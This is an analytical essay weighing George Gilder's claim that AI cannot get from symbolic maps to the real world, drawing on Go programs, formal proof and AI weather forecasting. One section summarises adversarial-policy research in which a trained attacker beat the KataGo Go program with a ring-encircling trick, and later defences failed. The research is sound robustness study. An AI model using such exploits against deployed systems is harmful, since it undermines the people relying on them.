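# George Gilder's argument that AI is confined to its maps and cannot reach the territory

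## Gilder's argument in Gaming AI

George Gilder (born 1939) is an American investor and writer on economics and technology. He became known for *Wealth and Poverty* (1981), a best-selling case for supply-side economics, and in *Life After Google* (2018) he predicted the decline of the large internet companies. In 1991 he co-founded the Discovery Institute, a think tank that promotes intelligent design, the view that living things are the work of a designing mind. Its imprint, Discovery Institute Press, published his 56-page book *Gaming AI: Why AI Can't Think but Can Transform Jobs* in October 2020. Gilder argues in the book that computers win at games because a game's symbols and its objects are the same thing. Everywhere else, he says, symbols only roughly match the world, and a human mind is needed to connect the two.

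The most detailed account of the book comes from the same organisation as the book. Mind Matters, a news site sponsored by the institute's Walter Bradley Center, ran a series of articles that quote Gilder with page numbers. The articles also include the site's own examples and explanations.

### The singularity

Gilder disputes the singularity, the predicted point at which machines surpass human minds and go on improving themselves. He traces the idea to I. J. Good, a mathematician and associate of Alan Turing. Mind Matters' *Why AI Geniuses Think They Can Create True Thinking Machines* (2020) reprints the passage from 1965 that Gilder quotes on page 33. Good defined an ultra-intelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion"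 would leave human intelligence far behind. Good's definition covers only what the machine can do and does not require it to understand anything.

Gilder thinks the prediction rests on a belief about brains. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, held that an electronic model of the chess champion Bobby Fischer's head would play like Fischer. Gilder calls this way of thinking the "materialist superstition" of computer science (p. 19). He also makes engineering arguments, such as that a human Go player's brain runs on fourteen watts or less while the computer draws on whole data centres. Better hardware could weaken these arguments about efficiency, but Gilder means his argument about maps to hold however good the hardware becomes.

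### Maps and territories

Gilder writes on page 37 that "the map is not the territory." A map here is any symbolic representation that a system uses in place of the real thing or situation, which is the territory. Street plans, patients' charts and tables of air pressures are all maps.

The phrase is much older than the book. The essay *The Map is Eating the Territory* credits it to Alfred Korzybski, the Polish-born founder of a "quasi-scientific" theory of language and thought called General Semantics. The essay adds that Stewart Brand made the phrase popular, and that his *Whole Earth Catalog* was one of the chief intellectual sources of Silicon Valley's ideologies. Gilder is therefore criticizing Silicon Valley with one of its own slogans.

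In *Science and Sanity* (1933), Korzybski wrote that a map is not its territory, but that a correct map has a similar structure to its territory, which accounts for its usefulness. People seldom quote the second half, which weakens the slogan somewhat. How far a machine can get with a map depends on how good the map is, and the slogan doesn't help us judge that because it is true of excellent and bad maps alike.

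### Six assumptions

On page 50 Gilder lists six assumptions that he attributes to believers in the singularity. Kadykalo (2021), in *Artifical Intelligence and Future of Human Jobs*, a review for a Ukrainian university journal, gives the whole list:

- Modeling: a computer can deterministically model a brain.
- Big Data: a bigger dataset is always better, with no diminishing returns.
- Binary Reality: "Reliable links exist between maps and territories, computational symbols, and their objects."
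- Ergodicity: "In the world, the same inputs always produce the same outputs."
- Locality: people's actions reflect only the physical forces acting directly on them.
- Digital Time: time is objective and comes in discrete steps.

Modeling, Locality and Digital Time are mostly about what a human mind is. Locality, for example, would mean that minds respond to local inputs and never to what Gilder calls "imagined or remembered outcomes" (quoted in Mind Matters' *Do Time and Space Mean the Same Thing to Humans*). Big Data is about quantity. The argument about maps depends on Binary Reality and Ergodicity, which Gilder uses in his own sense.

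If both assumptions were true, whatever a program worked out with its symbols would also be true of the objects they represent, and whatever held in the past would hold in the future. A machine that was good enough with symbols would then be good at everything. Go satisfies both assumptions because it is a closed domain, meaning that its stated rules completely fix the possible states, moves and outcomes. If either assumption fails outside the game, a victory at Go is poor evidence of what machines can do elsewhere.

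Believers in the singularity may not need these assumptions. Good's reasoning requires a machine that is better than people at designing machines. Such a machine would need better maps than human engineers use, but it would not need perfectly reliable links between symbols and objects, which human engineers have never had either.

### The argument in steps

Gilder never sets out the argument formally. A mostly sympathetic reviewer for the Independent Institute, another American think tank, complains that in such a short book "the nail is rarely driven home". The version below is pieced together from the book and Gilder's interviews.

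1. An AI system works inside a symbol system that its program gives it.
2. In games, the symbols and the objects coincide.
3. Everywhere else, the symbols and the objects diverge.
4. Only an interpreting mind can bridge the gap between them.
5. So AI remains a tool, and fears of superintelligence are misplaced.

Premise 1 comes from page 51, where Gilder says the AI universe can be encoded "in the symbol system of the program". He stated premises 2 and 3 most plainly in a podcast about the book, extracts of which appear in Mind Matters' *Why Is AI a Key Battleground in Philosophy and Religion?* He said that in Go "the symbols and the objects are the same", so a computer running through games at billions of cycles a second will obviously beat a person. In the rest of life, he argued, symbols are only labels, and "they got to be applied by human minds, to reality". For premise 4 he borrows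 the term "interpretant" from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce and uses it for the human mind to which a symbol means something. Mind Matters' *Why AI Geniuses Haven’t Created True Thinking Machines* (2020) gives its own example, in which someone looks at a carton of eggs and thinks "12". Without that person, the numeral has nothing to do with the eggs. The conclusion is on page 53, where Gilder writes that AI poses "no threat" to the human brain.

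The argument depends mostly on premise 4. The first three premises show only that an AI system can be wrong about the world in a way that a Go program cannot be wrong about Go. But people can be wrong about the world for the same reason, because their words and numbers are not the things they stand for. If people can get beyond their symbols and machines cannot, the difference must come from the interpretant.

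Gilder's treatment of Go raises a problem for his argument. On page 36 he writes that the stones mean nothing without an interpretant: "There is no winning or losing. There is no game." Yet DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the best human players, and on Gilder's account it had no interpretant inside it. So even if a game needs an interpretant to have meaning, a machine can play it superbly without one. If premise 4 is only the same claim about the rest of the world, a machine might one day run a company or design its own successor while understanding none of it. That machine would satisfy Good's definition, and the fears that Gilder dismisses would stand. To reach step 5, he needs the stronger premise that a machine without a human interpreter will also *perform* worse than people do.

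The Independent Institute's reviewer thinks the argument turns on a deeper question, whether human minds are just a product of material forces. He allows that artificial general intelligence is possible in principle if they are, even if present technology cannot deliver it, but considers it impossible if they are not. He sides with Gilder and calls the materialist assumption "tenuous". But his point also shows how much premise 4 takes for granted. Readers who think that brains are physical and interpret symbols already believe that some physical things can interpret symbols, and will want to know why a computer never could.

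### Three claims that Gilder runs together

Mind Matters' *Maps Are Not Territories and Reality Needn't Follow Our Rules* quotes the central passage from page 51 at length. In it, Gilder says that the program provides the symbol system, that AI treats its symbols as accurate renderings of objects, and that it leaves out the "necessary interpretant" between symbol and object. He treats these three claims as a single complaint, but evidence against one may not affect the others.

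One of Gilder's claims is that programmers supply the map, which anyone can check by looking at how a particular system got its representations. He had already said in a 2018 interview with the Hoover Institution that AI "requires an oracle just like any other machine extension", where the oracle is the human programmer. But many current systems learn from data a representation of their surroundings that nobody wrote down, and use it to predict or plan. Researchers call this a world model. Gilder partly concedes the point on page 38, where he describes an interpretation "created by machine learning" out of enormous amounts of data. He objects there that data record only the past, which is a different objection from saying that a programmer supplied the map.

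Another claim is that the map differs from the world. This is true of every map, learned or hand-made, so a machine that learned its own map is not a counterexample. The size of the difference is an open question, and so is whether it grows or shrinks as the machine keeps working. Gilder expects the difference to grow because the input measurements are always slightly wrong.

The conclusion depends on the last claim, that only a human mind can connect map and world. That claim would be in doubt if a machine could use its own measurements to find and correct errors in its map without a person's help. Gilder has one argument for the claim that does not depend on meaning. On page 38 he says that when many individual minds interpret symbols, they check one another and so limit their mistakes, whereas a single machine interpretation perpetuates its errors. This argument has some merit, but it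 supports having many interpreters and gives no reason why all of them must be human.

### The worm and the fly

Gilder uses *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm a millimetre long, to argue that a complete map can explain little. At the time of the book, it was the only animal for which biologists had a detailed connectome, or full wiring diagram. According to Gilder, mapping its 300 neurons and 7,000 connections took ten years (p. 34). He then quotes Anthony Stretton, who had studied nematode nerves for four decades. Stretton told him that the connectome does not explain how the worm's brain works, and that "in many ways" he had known more about that brain when he started. Gilder concludes on the next page that even the position of every molecule in a computer would not reveal the computer's function to someone who lacked the "source code".

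The worm example supports the claim that maps leave things out. The Independent Institute's reviewer lists some of what the worm's map omits, including the strength of the connections, the neurons' firing patterns and the chemicals that change how neurons behave. But the example does not support the claim that a human mind bridges the gap between map and territory, because the scientists had the whole map and still could not say how the worm's brain worked.

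Researchers have since mapped the brain of an adult fruit fly, which has roughly 140,000 neurons, and models built on fly wiring diagrams have done better than Stretton's remark would suggest. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Philip Shiu and colleagues, 2024) simulated the whole brain from its connections and from estimates of which chemical signal each neuron sends. When the simulated neurons that sense sugar were activated, the model correctly predicted which other neurons respond to taste and which ones the fly needs to start feeding. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Janne Lappalainen and colleagues, 2024) trained a network with the wiring of the fly's motion-detecting circuits to detect motion, which filled in properties the diagram lacks. The activity of its simulated neurons agreed with measurements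 from many earlier experiments.

These predictions concern particular circuits. Shiu's model leaves out hunger and other internal states, as well as much of the brain's slower chemical signalling. Neither model predicts what a free-moving fly will do next or how it learns. Stretton was right that wiring alone is not enough, but researchers could recover some of what was missing, in the vision model by training a network on a task.

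### From 2018 to 2026

Gilder held this conclusion before he had the map-and-territory argument for it. In the Hoover interview, recorded in August 2018, the host Peter Robinson asked whether machines would merely never be smart enough to take over or whether it was impossible in principle. "It's, in principle, impossible," Gilder answered. He reasoned that computers are deterministic, that creativity is surprise while a surprise from a machine is a breakdown, and that "consciousness produces thinking" and not the reverse. He also appealed to Kurt Gödel's theorem on the limits of formal systems, but not to the distinction between map and territory. He granted that machines outperform people "in certain functions", as an abacus does.

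*Gaming AI* (2020) keeps Gilder's earlier points about creativity and consciousness and adds the contrast between games and the world. That contrast gave him a reason he had previously lacked for not counting AlphaGo's victory against his argument. He has since named one danger in AI, which comes from its users. In a remark reprinted by Mind Matters, he said that people "worship it and defer to it".

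In *Freedom and the Future*, published in the summer issue of the *Claremont Review of Books*, Gilder (2026) returns to the subject while reviewing *How Progress Ends* by the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey. Recounting Frey's case against planning an economy with AI, he writes that AI's skill with language, logic and mathematics "blinds it" to the complexity of the actual world. He adds that AI "does not obviate human intellect but depends on it to explore the world". He also uses the phrase "materialist superstition" again, but now for the belief that natural resources are running out. His list of things that machines do well has grown since 2020 to include "linguistic regularities". His claim that AI depends on human intellect is more modest than the interview's claim of impossibility, though nothing in the review withdraws the earlier view. The evidence is dated, since the only test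 scores he cites, from a reasoning test named ARC, stop at 2024.

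## Go and mathematical proof: when the symbols are the objects

Go is Gilder's main example of a game that machines are bound to win. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. In a passage on pages 50 and 51, reprinted in Mind Matters' *Are Computers That Win at Chess Smarter Than Geniuses?*, Gilder calls the game "deterministic and ergodic" and adds that the "stones are at once symbols and objects; they are always mutually congruent."

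He means that a stone does not stand for anything off the board. A street plan can still show a bridge that has collapsed, but a Go stone has nothing behind it that could change. If a computer file lists which points hold stones, whose turn it is and which positions have already occurred, it contains everything the rules take into account, and a program working from it cannot be wrong about the state of the game. The earlier positions matter because most versions of the rules forbid players to repeat one. Gilder is therefore slightly wrong that a given arrangement of stones always produces the same results, though his argument does not depend on that claim.

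The file doesn't show who will win from here, which is what players most want to know. The rules settle that in principle, because Go is finite and has no dice or hidden pieces. But *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) puts the number of possible positions at about 10^172, too many for any computer to work through. So every player, human or machine, has to estimate who is ahead. That estimate is a map, because it represents the position's true prospects and can be wrong about them.

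### How AlphaGo chose its moves

AlphaGo, built by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, relied on such estimates. It beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and the Chinese champion Ke Jie in 2017. The AI researcher Kai-Fu Lee, cited in the Computer History Museum's *AI and Play, Part 2*, called these defeats East Asia's "Sputnik moment". Lee Sedol won one of his five games. According to *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), AlphaGo had not predicted his 78th move in the fourth game and then made an error.

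The program combined search with neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions of numbers that training adjusts. Given a position, the networks produced a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The program then followed the likelier moves to new positions, evaluated those, and used the results to update its estimates for the moves that led there. It spent more time on the lines that were turning out well, then played the move it had explored most.

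The original AlphaGo learned partly from records of human games. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, used none. A *Quanta* article quoted in Mind Matters' *Why AI Chess Champs Are Not Taking Over the World* says that AlphaGo Zero started with the rules and played against itself, making random moves at first. From these games, its network learned to pick immediately the moves that search had chosen, and to predict which side would win. The improved network then made the next round of search better. AlphaGo Zero later won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee.

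Mind Matters explains such victories by saying that AI succeeds where the skill required is calculation. But much of the skill lies in judgement that the program learned and no programmer wrote down. KataGo, which Wang and colleagues describe as the strongest Go program available to the public, learns in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero. With its search switched off, it plays the moves its network favours and is still about as strong as one of the hundred best players in Europe.

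### Learned rules and hidden cards

DeepMind gave AlphaGo Zero the rules, so Gilder could still say that programmers had supplied the map. That is harder to say of MuZero, a later DeepMind program. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes how MuZero turns an image of the board into a "hidden state", a set of numbers whose meaning nobody fixes in advance. It learns to predict how each move would change that state, and it plans by searching through these predictions without using the rules. According to the paper, it can "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics" that lead to accurate planning. MuZero played Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) at a superhuman level and set records on Atari video games.

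People still chose the games, told MuZero which moves were legal in the actual position, and set winning as the goal. Gilder's claim therefore holds for its goals but not for the map it used for planning, because MuZero learned that representation from play.

Mind Matters also counts poker among the games in which "the map is the territory." Poker is a closed domain, since its rules fix the possible hands, bets and payoffs. But each player sees only some of the cards, and the next card is random, so the same hand played the same way can win or lose. Poker therefore violates Gilder's condition that the same inputs always produce the same outputs.

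Noam Brown, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, complained in the 2018 *Quanta* article that most real strategic interactions involve hidden information and that AI researchers had neglected it. A year later he and his supervisor, Tuomas Sandholm, published Pluribus, a program that beat elite professionals over 10,000 hands of six-player Texas hold'em, a game of both chance and hidden information. Pluribus had practised against copies of itself. After each practice hand it calculated how much better or worse the alternatives would have done, and it shifted towards those that would have won more. It also varied its actions at random in calculated proportions, which made its cards hard to infer from its bets.

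### The attacks on KataGo

A program's estimate of who is ahead can also be badly wrong. Wang and colleagues trained a rival program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The rival could run positions through KataGo's network and read the output, but it had to play by the ordinary rules. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions per move.

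The rival plays Go poorly, and amateurs beat it. It wins by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring, a danger that KataGo does not detect until too late. Human experts have learned the trick and used it, without a computer's help, to beat several superhuman programs. KataGo misjudged which stones were safe even though its record of the board was perfect. A machine can therefore make serious errors even where the symbols are the objects.

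KataGo's developer responded by adding such positions to the program's training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others by training new attackers, with KataGo searching 65,536 positions per move:

| Defence | Games won by the new attacker |
|---|---|
| Training on known trap positions (KataGo of May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 42% |
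| A different type of network, the vision transformer | 78% |

A mixed design, described in *ResTNet* (2024), significantly reduced the original attack's average success rate from 70%, but Tseng and colleagues note that it was still vulnerable. In their final version, published in April 2025, they concluded that none of the three defences withstood an attacker that had adapted to it.

They suspect self-play is the cause. A program that plays only itself seldom meets an opponent without the same blind spots. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) shows how this can happen in games that a computer can solve completely, such as Chomp, in which players take turns biting pieces off a chocolate bar and try to avoid the poisoned corner. In self-play on a 9-by-10 bar, a standard program reached 487 positions that were lost for the player about to move. In 15 of them that player won anyway,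 because the other side, played by the same program, failed to exploit its advantage. Training on such a result teaches the program to misjudge the position.

These findings support Gilder's point on page 38 that a single machine interpretation perpetuates its errors. He could also point out that amateurs handle ring-shaped groups easily, while KataGo has not learned to do so reliably, even with extra training. But another program found the weakness. Exposing it required an opponent that played differently from KataGo, but not necessarily a human one.

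### Determinism and ergodicity

When Gilder calls Go "deterministic and ergodic", he treats two separate properties as one. His Ergodicity assumption describes determinism, and he speaks of "determinist expectations" in the podcast reported in Mind Matters' *Has the Singularity Been Called Off?* (2020). In mathematics, a process is ergodic if its average over time in one run equals its average over all possible runs.

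A process can be deterministic or ergodic without being both. A stopped clock is deterministic but not ergodic, because the hour it always shows is not the average across all stopped clocks. Tosses of a fair coin are random but ergodic, because one person who keeps tossing will get about the same share of heads as a large crowd tossing once each.

The physicist Ole Peters popularized a gamble that shows why the difference matters. A player stakes $100, and each round a fair coin flip multiplies the stake by 1.5 or 0.6. The average multiplier is (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05, so the average stake over many players grows by 5% a round. But in the long run a single player wins about as often as they lose, and a win and a loss together multiply the stake by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. That is a loss of 10% every two rounds, or about 5% a round, since √0.9 ≈ 0.949.

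After two rounds the four equally likely results are $225, $90, $90 and $36. They average $110.25, yet three out of four players have lost money. After 100 rounds the median player has about 52 cents, but a few enormous winners raise the average to about $13,150.

A program that looked only at the average across players would recommend this ruinous bet. But a computer can easily calculate or simulate what happens to a single player. A program seeking the best long-run growth for one player would find that the player should risk only a quarter of the money each round. The multipliers would then be 1.125 and 0.9, and the money would grow by about 0.6% a round. So non-ergodicity alone does not put a process beyond AI. But the calculation depends on accurate odds, and outside a casino the odds may be unknown or may change.

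### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Formal mathematics is also a closed domain. Axioms and rules of inference determine what counts as a proof, and a proof written out in full is the object itself, much as a Go stone is. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude.

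In 1859, Bernhard Riemann hypothesized that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line in the complex plane. The function encodes the prime numbers, and *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that the hypothesis, if true, gives the best possible bound on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value.

Alpöge published a four-page note but no conventional paper. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checking programs had accepted the proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Michael Rubinstein reports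 that his own checks found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. He later confirmed a 76,000-line version.

These checks leave one possible gap between symbols and meaning. A computer can confirm that the code proves a certain formula, but this doesn't establish that the formula expresses what Riemann meant. For that, the Lean and Mathlib communities relied on a statement of the hypothesis that human experts had vetted in Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematical library. Two programs then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement. The experts' vetting did require Gilder's interpretant, though it was a small task compared with the proof.

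Alpöge's part was larger. He guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof also uses published results by earlier mathematicians, as most human proofs do. An explanation that people can follow has taken longer. By November 22, Rubinstein had written a 265-page guide with help from Claude and two other AI systems, but it still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright.

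### Whether machines can create

The proof fits Gilder's account of closed domains, but it counts against his claim that machines cannot create. His contrast between human surprises and machine breakdowns rests on Shannon's idea that information is surprise. "Machines can't be minds," he says in remarks quoted by the economics website Econlib. "Information theory shows that." In *Gaming AI* he also draws on computer engineer Robert J. Marks's view that creativity is "non-algorithmic" (p. 46). More recently, he called ChatGPT "a consensus engine" in a remark reprinted in Mind Matters' *Gilder* (2023).

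Shannon's measure of information depends on what the receiver expects. An outcome with probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so one with a 1-in-1,024 chance carries ten bits. A deterministic machine can therefore surprise anyone who cannot work out its output in advance, including the people who built it. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee surprised commentators, who at first took it for a mistake. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), human players have since improved by breaking away from traditional strategies. That improvement is strong evidence that AlphaGo's surprising play was not a malfunction.

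In the Hoover Institution interview, Gilder said that engineers only simulate creativity by adding randomness, and that "randomness is minus information". But Shannon's measure of information, entropy, is highest for a completely random source. The Independent Institute's reviewer notes that Gilder himself describes creativity as "high-entropy, unexpected bits" (p. 49). Randomness alone is not creative, though. AlphaGo Zero's random opening moves became useful only because the program learned which moves led to wins.

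Every human proof only brings out what the axioms already contain, yet few people would say that the mathematicians who worked on the hypothesis for 167 years were attempting nothing creative. Gilder therefore could not easily dismiss a formal proof on that ground. He could more plausibly credit Alpöge with the creative part, since it is hard to say how much of the approach was Claude's. This argument is weaker for an earlier result. Anthropic reports that Claude failed when asked to attempt the Riemann hypothesis but found something else about the zeta function, an "unintended byproduct" of the request. Nobody had asked for that result, though it built on mathematicians' earlier ideas.

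If Gilder means that only a conscious being can create, no proof found by a machine could refute him, but then his claim sets no limit on what machines can discover.

### Gödel's theorem and Turing's oracle

Gilder also argues that mathematics shows why machines need people. In the Hoover Institution interview, he said that, according to Gödel, "any logical system whatsoever" depends on propositions that it cannot prove. Gilder took his idea of the programmer as an oracle from Turing. The review of *Gaming AI* in Investing by the Books' *Gilder, George* describes the same argument in the book.

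Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, is narrower than that. In its modern form, it applies to any consistent formal system that includes a modest amount of whole-number arithmetic and whose axioms a mechanical procedure can list. Every such system has a statement in its language that it can neither prove nor disprove. The theorem doesn't apply to some weaker systems. For example, whole-number arithmetic with addition but no multiplication can prove or disprove every statement in its language.

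Gödel's theorem doesn't require a human mind outside the system. A person can add the unprovable statement as a new axiom, but so can a program, and in either case the enlarged system has an unprovable statement of its own. The theorem also didn't prevent a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which turned out to follow from Lean's standard axioms.

Turing introduced the oracle in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939). Some questions are beyond every ordinary computing machine, such as whether any given program will eventually stop. Turing imagined a machine that could get correct answers to such questions from an oracle, and he asked which problems that machine still could not solve. He wrote that the oracle "cannot be a machine", which may have encouraged Gilder's reading. But human programmers are not oracles in this sense, because as far as we know, no programmer can tell for every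 program whether it will stop. An ordinary computer needs a program but not an oracle, and another program can write that program.

The philosopher J. R. Lucas made a stronger argument from Gödel's theorem in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). Suppose that a mathematician's powers are exactly those of some formal system F. Gödel's method produces a statement G that is true exactly when F cannot prove it. If F is consistent, F cannot prove G, so G is true. The mathematician can follow this reasoning and see that G is true, so the mathematician is not equivalent to F. Since the same reasoning works for any F, Lucas concluded that no machine can match a human mind.

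The standard answer goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1960. The mathematician has shown only that G is true *if* F is consistent, and F can prove that much too. To assert G outright, the mathematician must know that F is consistent. People have good grounds for believing this of simple systems of arithmetic, but a system that captured everything a mathematician could ever accept would be too complicated for anyone to be sure it was consistent. Even experts misjudge much smaller systems. Gottlob Frege spent years building a logical foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that it was inconsistent.

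Penrose offered a new version of the argument in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), which assumes that mathematicians know their own reasoning is sound. The philosopher David Chalmers replied in 1995 that this assumption leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not the mathematicians are machines. Gödel was more cautious than Lucas or Penrose. In a 1951 lecture he concluded that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems that it can never solve. He favoured the first possibility but did not claim to have proved it.

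## Weather, medicine and driving: when the world departs from the model

Gilder expects a machine's errors to multiply when it works outside games and proofs. In a passage on page 51 that Mind Matters reprints, he writes that symbols and objects "are only roughly correlated" and that maps and territories constantly diverge, as with "climate data and the actual weather." Errors then add up, he writes, "as readily and relentlessly on gigahertz computers as lily pads" on a pond. This alludes to a riddle in which lily pads double every day and cover a pond on day 30. Half the water is still clear on day 29, so the danger is easy to miss.

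Weather is a good test of this remark because small errors do multiply there. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a computer simulation from a printout that rounded its numbers to three decimal places. The new run soon looked nothing like the old one.

### How an AI system forecasts the weather

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs two forecasting systems side by side. The older one, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), calculates the weather from equations for the movement, heat and moisture of the air. The Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), in regular service since February 2025, relies on patterns in past weather instead of those equations.

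*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) describes how AIFS is trained, mainly on ECMWF's reconstruction of the world's weather from 1979 to 2022. The network receives the state of the atmosphere at one moment and six hours earlier, and predicts the state six hours ahead. Training compares the prediction with the recorded weather and adjusts the network to reduce the error. To forecast further ahead, AIFS uses its own prediction as input and predicts again, so a ten-day forecast takes forty steps. A second stage of training trains the network to forecast from its own output, up to three days ahead.

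AIFS takes in no measurements during those forty steps, so within a single forecast it is the kind of machine Gilder has in mind. Its errors grow, as do those of physics-based models. Magnusson (2026), in *Forecasting the European heatwaves of May to July 2026*, found that ECMWF's forecasts for France caught the timing of the main hot spells two weeks ahead, but at longer range were little guide to which weeks would be hot.

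But ECMWF starts a new forecast every six hours, each from an estimate of the current weather everywhere, called an analysis. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) explains that software produces the analysis by combining readings from satellites, weather stations, aircraft and other sources with a short forecast made earlier. The readings correct that forecast, which fills in places that no instrument covers.

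Suppose a temperature estimate is wrong by 1 degree and the error doubles every day. Without correction, it would grow by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 in ten days. A real error would level off sooner because the weather varies within limits, but the forecast would be useless by then. Now suppose each day's observations remove three quarters of the error. On the first day, the error grows to 2 degrees and the observations cut it to 0.5. At that rate the error halves each day, and after ten days it is below a thousandth of a degree.

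More generally, if an error multiplies by *g* each day and the observations leave a fraction *r* of it, the error shrinks whenever *g* × *r* is less than 1. If the error doubles daily, removing more than half of it each day is enough. Measurements also add some error, so the total never reaches zero. If each day's readings added 0.1 degree in the example, the total would settle at 0.2 degrees, because each day it would halve to 0.1 and the readings would add 0.1 back. Gilder's lily pads therefore describe the error only in a model that new measurements don't correct.

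Gilder could reply that people do the correcting, and they do some of it. *Behind every forecast* (Dahoui, English and colleagues, 2026) describes how ECMWF compares each instrument's readings with what the latest short forecast expected at that time and place. A large difference may mean that the forecast is wrong or that the instrument is failing. Millions of readings arrive every day, too many to check by hand, so software looks for anomalies. Staff investigate problems and decide whether to keep using an instrument. People therefore maintain the link between the model and the weather, but software calculates the daily correction without them.

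### AIFS against the physics-based model

In most respects AIFS now forecasts better than the IFS, the system built on equations. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, AIFS's errors are 5 to 15% lower for most variables up to 15 days ahead, and its rain forecasts are as accurate up to a day further ahead. It is also much better at predicting the paths of tropical cyclones, though it tends to underestimate their strength. Its grid is coarser, with points about 31 km apart compared with 9 km for the IFS.

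These scores count against Gilder's claim that programmers supply the map. Scientists wrote the equations in the IFS, but nobody wrote down the relationships that AIFS uses. Some have been wrong. Slides from ECMWF (2026) describe a fault nicknamed "rain pox", in which AIFS forecast blobs of rain far from any real weather system because it had learned a false connection between soil moisture and rainfall. The connection did little harm until an update to the IFS changed the soil moisture figures that AIFS starts from. ECMWF's staff corrected the figures and retrained the system to give soil moisture less weight, which also slightly improved its scores.

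Record-breaking weather is a harder test because it bears on Gilder's objection that data record only the past. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared several AI models with ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. They used temperatures and wind speeds from 2018 and 2020 that broke the records of 1979 to 2017, the AI models' training period. The physics-based forecast was more accurate for heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time. The further a temperature exceeded the old record, the more the AI models underestimated it.

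Two later papers complicate this apparent evidence for Gilder. The first, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), concerns how forecasts are scored. A test that looks only at days when a record fell favors a model that predicts records too often, because its false alarms don't count. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues found that the physics-based model tended to win such tests, while AI models generally did better on measures that also penalized false alarms. The AI models missed more records, and the physics-based model predicted more that never occurred. Zhang and colleagues had tried to allow for this problem with a second test, which the physics-based model also won, so an oversight doesn't fully explain the disagreement.

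The other complication is the training objective, which usually penalizes the square of the error and so makes a model forecast the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow is equally likely to reach 30 or 40 degrees. A forecast of 35 is always wrong by 5, for an average squared error of 25, while a forecast of 40 is right half the time but has an average squared error of 50. The model therefore learns to forecast 35, and it will miss every 40-degree day even if it has correctly learned that such days are likely.

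Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, avoided this by testing two AI models that produce a range of possible forecasts, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen. They compared them with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, a set of forecasts run from slightly different starting points. In 2022, between 39 and 45% of heat records over land were hotter than anything in the physics-based ensemble, depending on how far ahead the forecast was made. The figure was 9 to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11 to 21% for WeatherGen. A standard statistical adjustment lowered the physics-based ensemble's figure to 9 to 16%, but it still scored worse than the AI models on broader measures of extreme heat.

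So learning from the past does not by itself stop a model from predicting unprecedented heat. But the result covers only heat in one year, and none of these three comparisons included AIFS, whose record on extremes is uneven. Magnusson found that AIFS's short-range forecasts were closer to the observed temperatures than the IFS's in two examples from the 2026 heatwaves, at London Heathrow and around Angers in France. Yet Moldovan and colleagues report that AIFS forecasts heavy rain too rarely. Gascón (2026), in *Comparing AIFS and high-resolution IFS (4.4km) simulations for 2-m temperature extremes*, found many false alarms for extreme heat in mountainous areas. At one valley station in winter, AIFS's forecasts for three days ahead averaged almost 5 degrees too warm because it missed the cold air that collects there at night. On a mountain top the IFS did worse, at about 4.6 degrees too cold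 compared with 1.4 for AIFS.

### Medicine, on paper and in the clinic

Mind Matters gives medicine as another example of the map failing. It argues that AI has had "more mixed results in medicine than in Go" partly because "Diseases don't have to follow rules." The site offers this explanation as its own and cites no page of *Gaming AI* for it. The site's example is IBM's Watson, which won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011 and then disappointed in hospitals. The medical news site STAT reported in 2018, from internal IBM documents, that the company had trained Watson's cancer adviser on a small number of hypothetical patients rather than real records.

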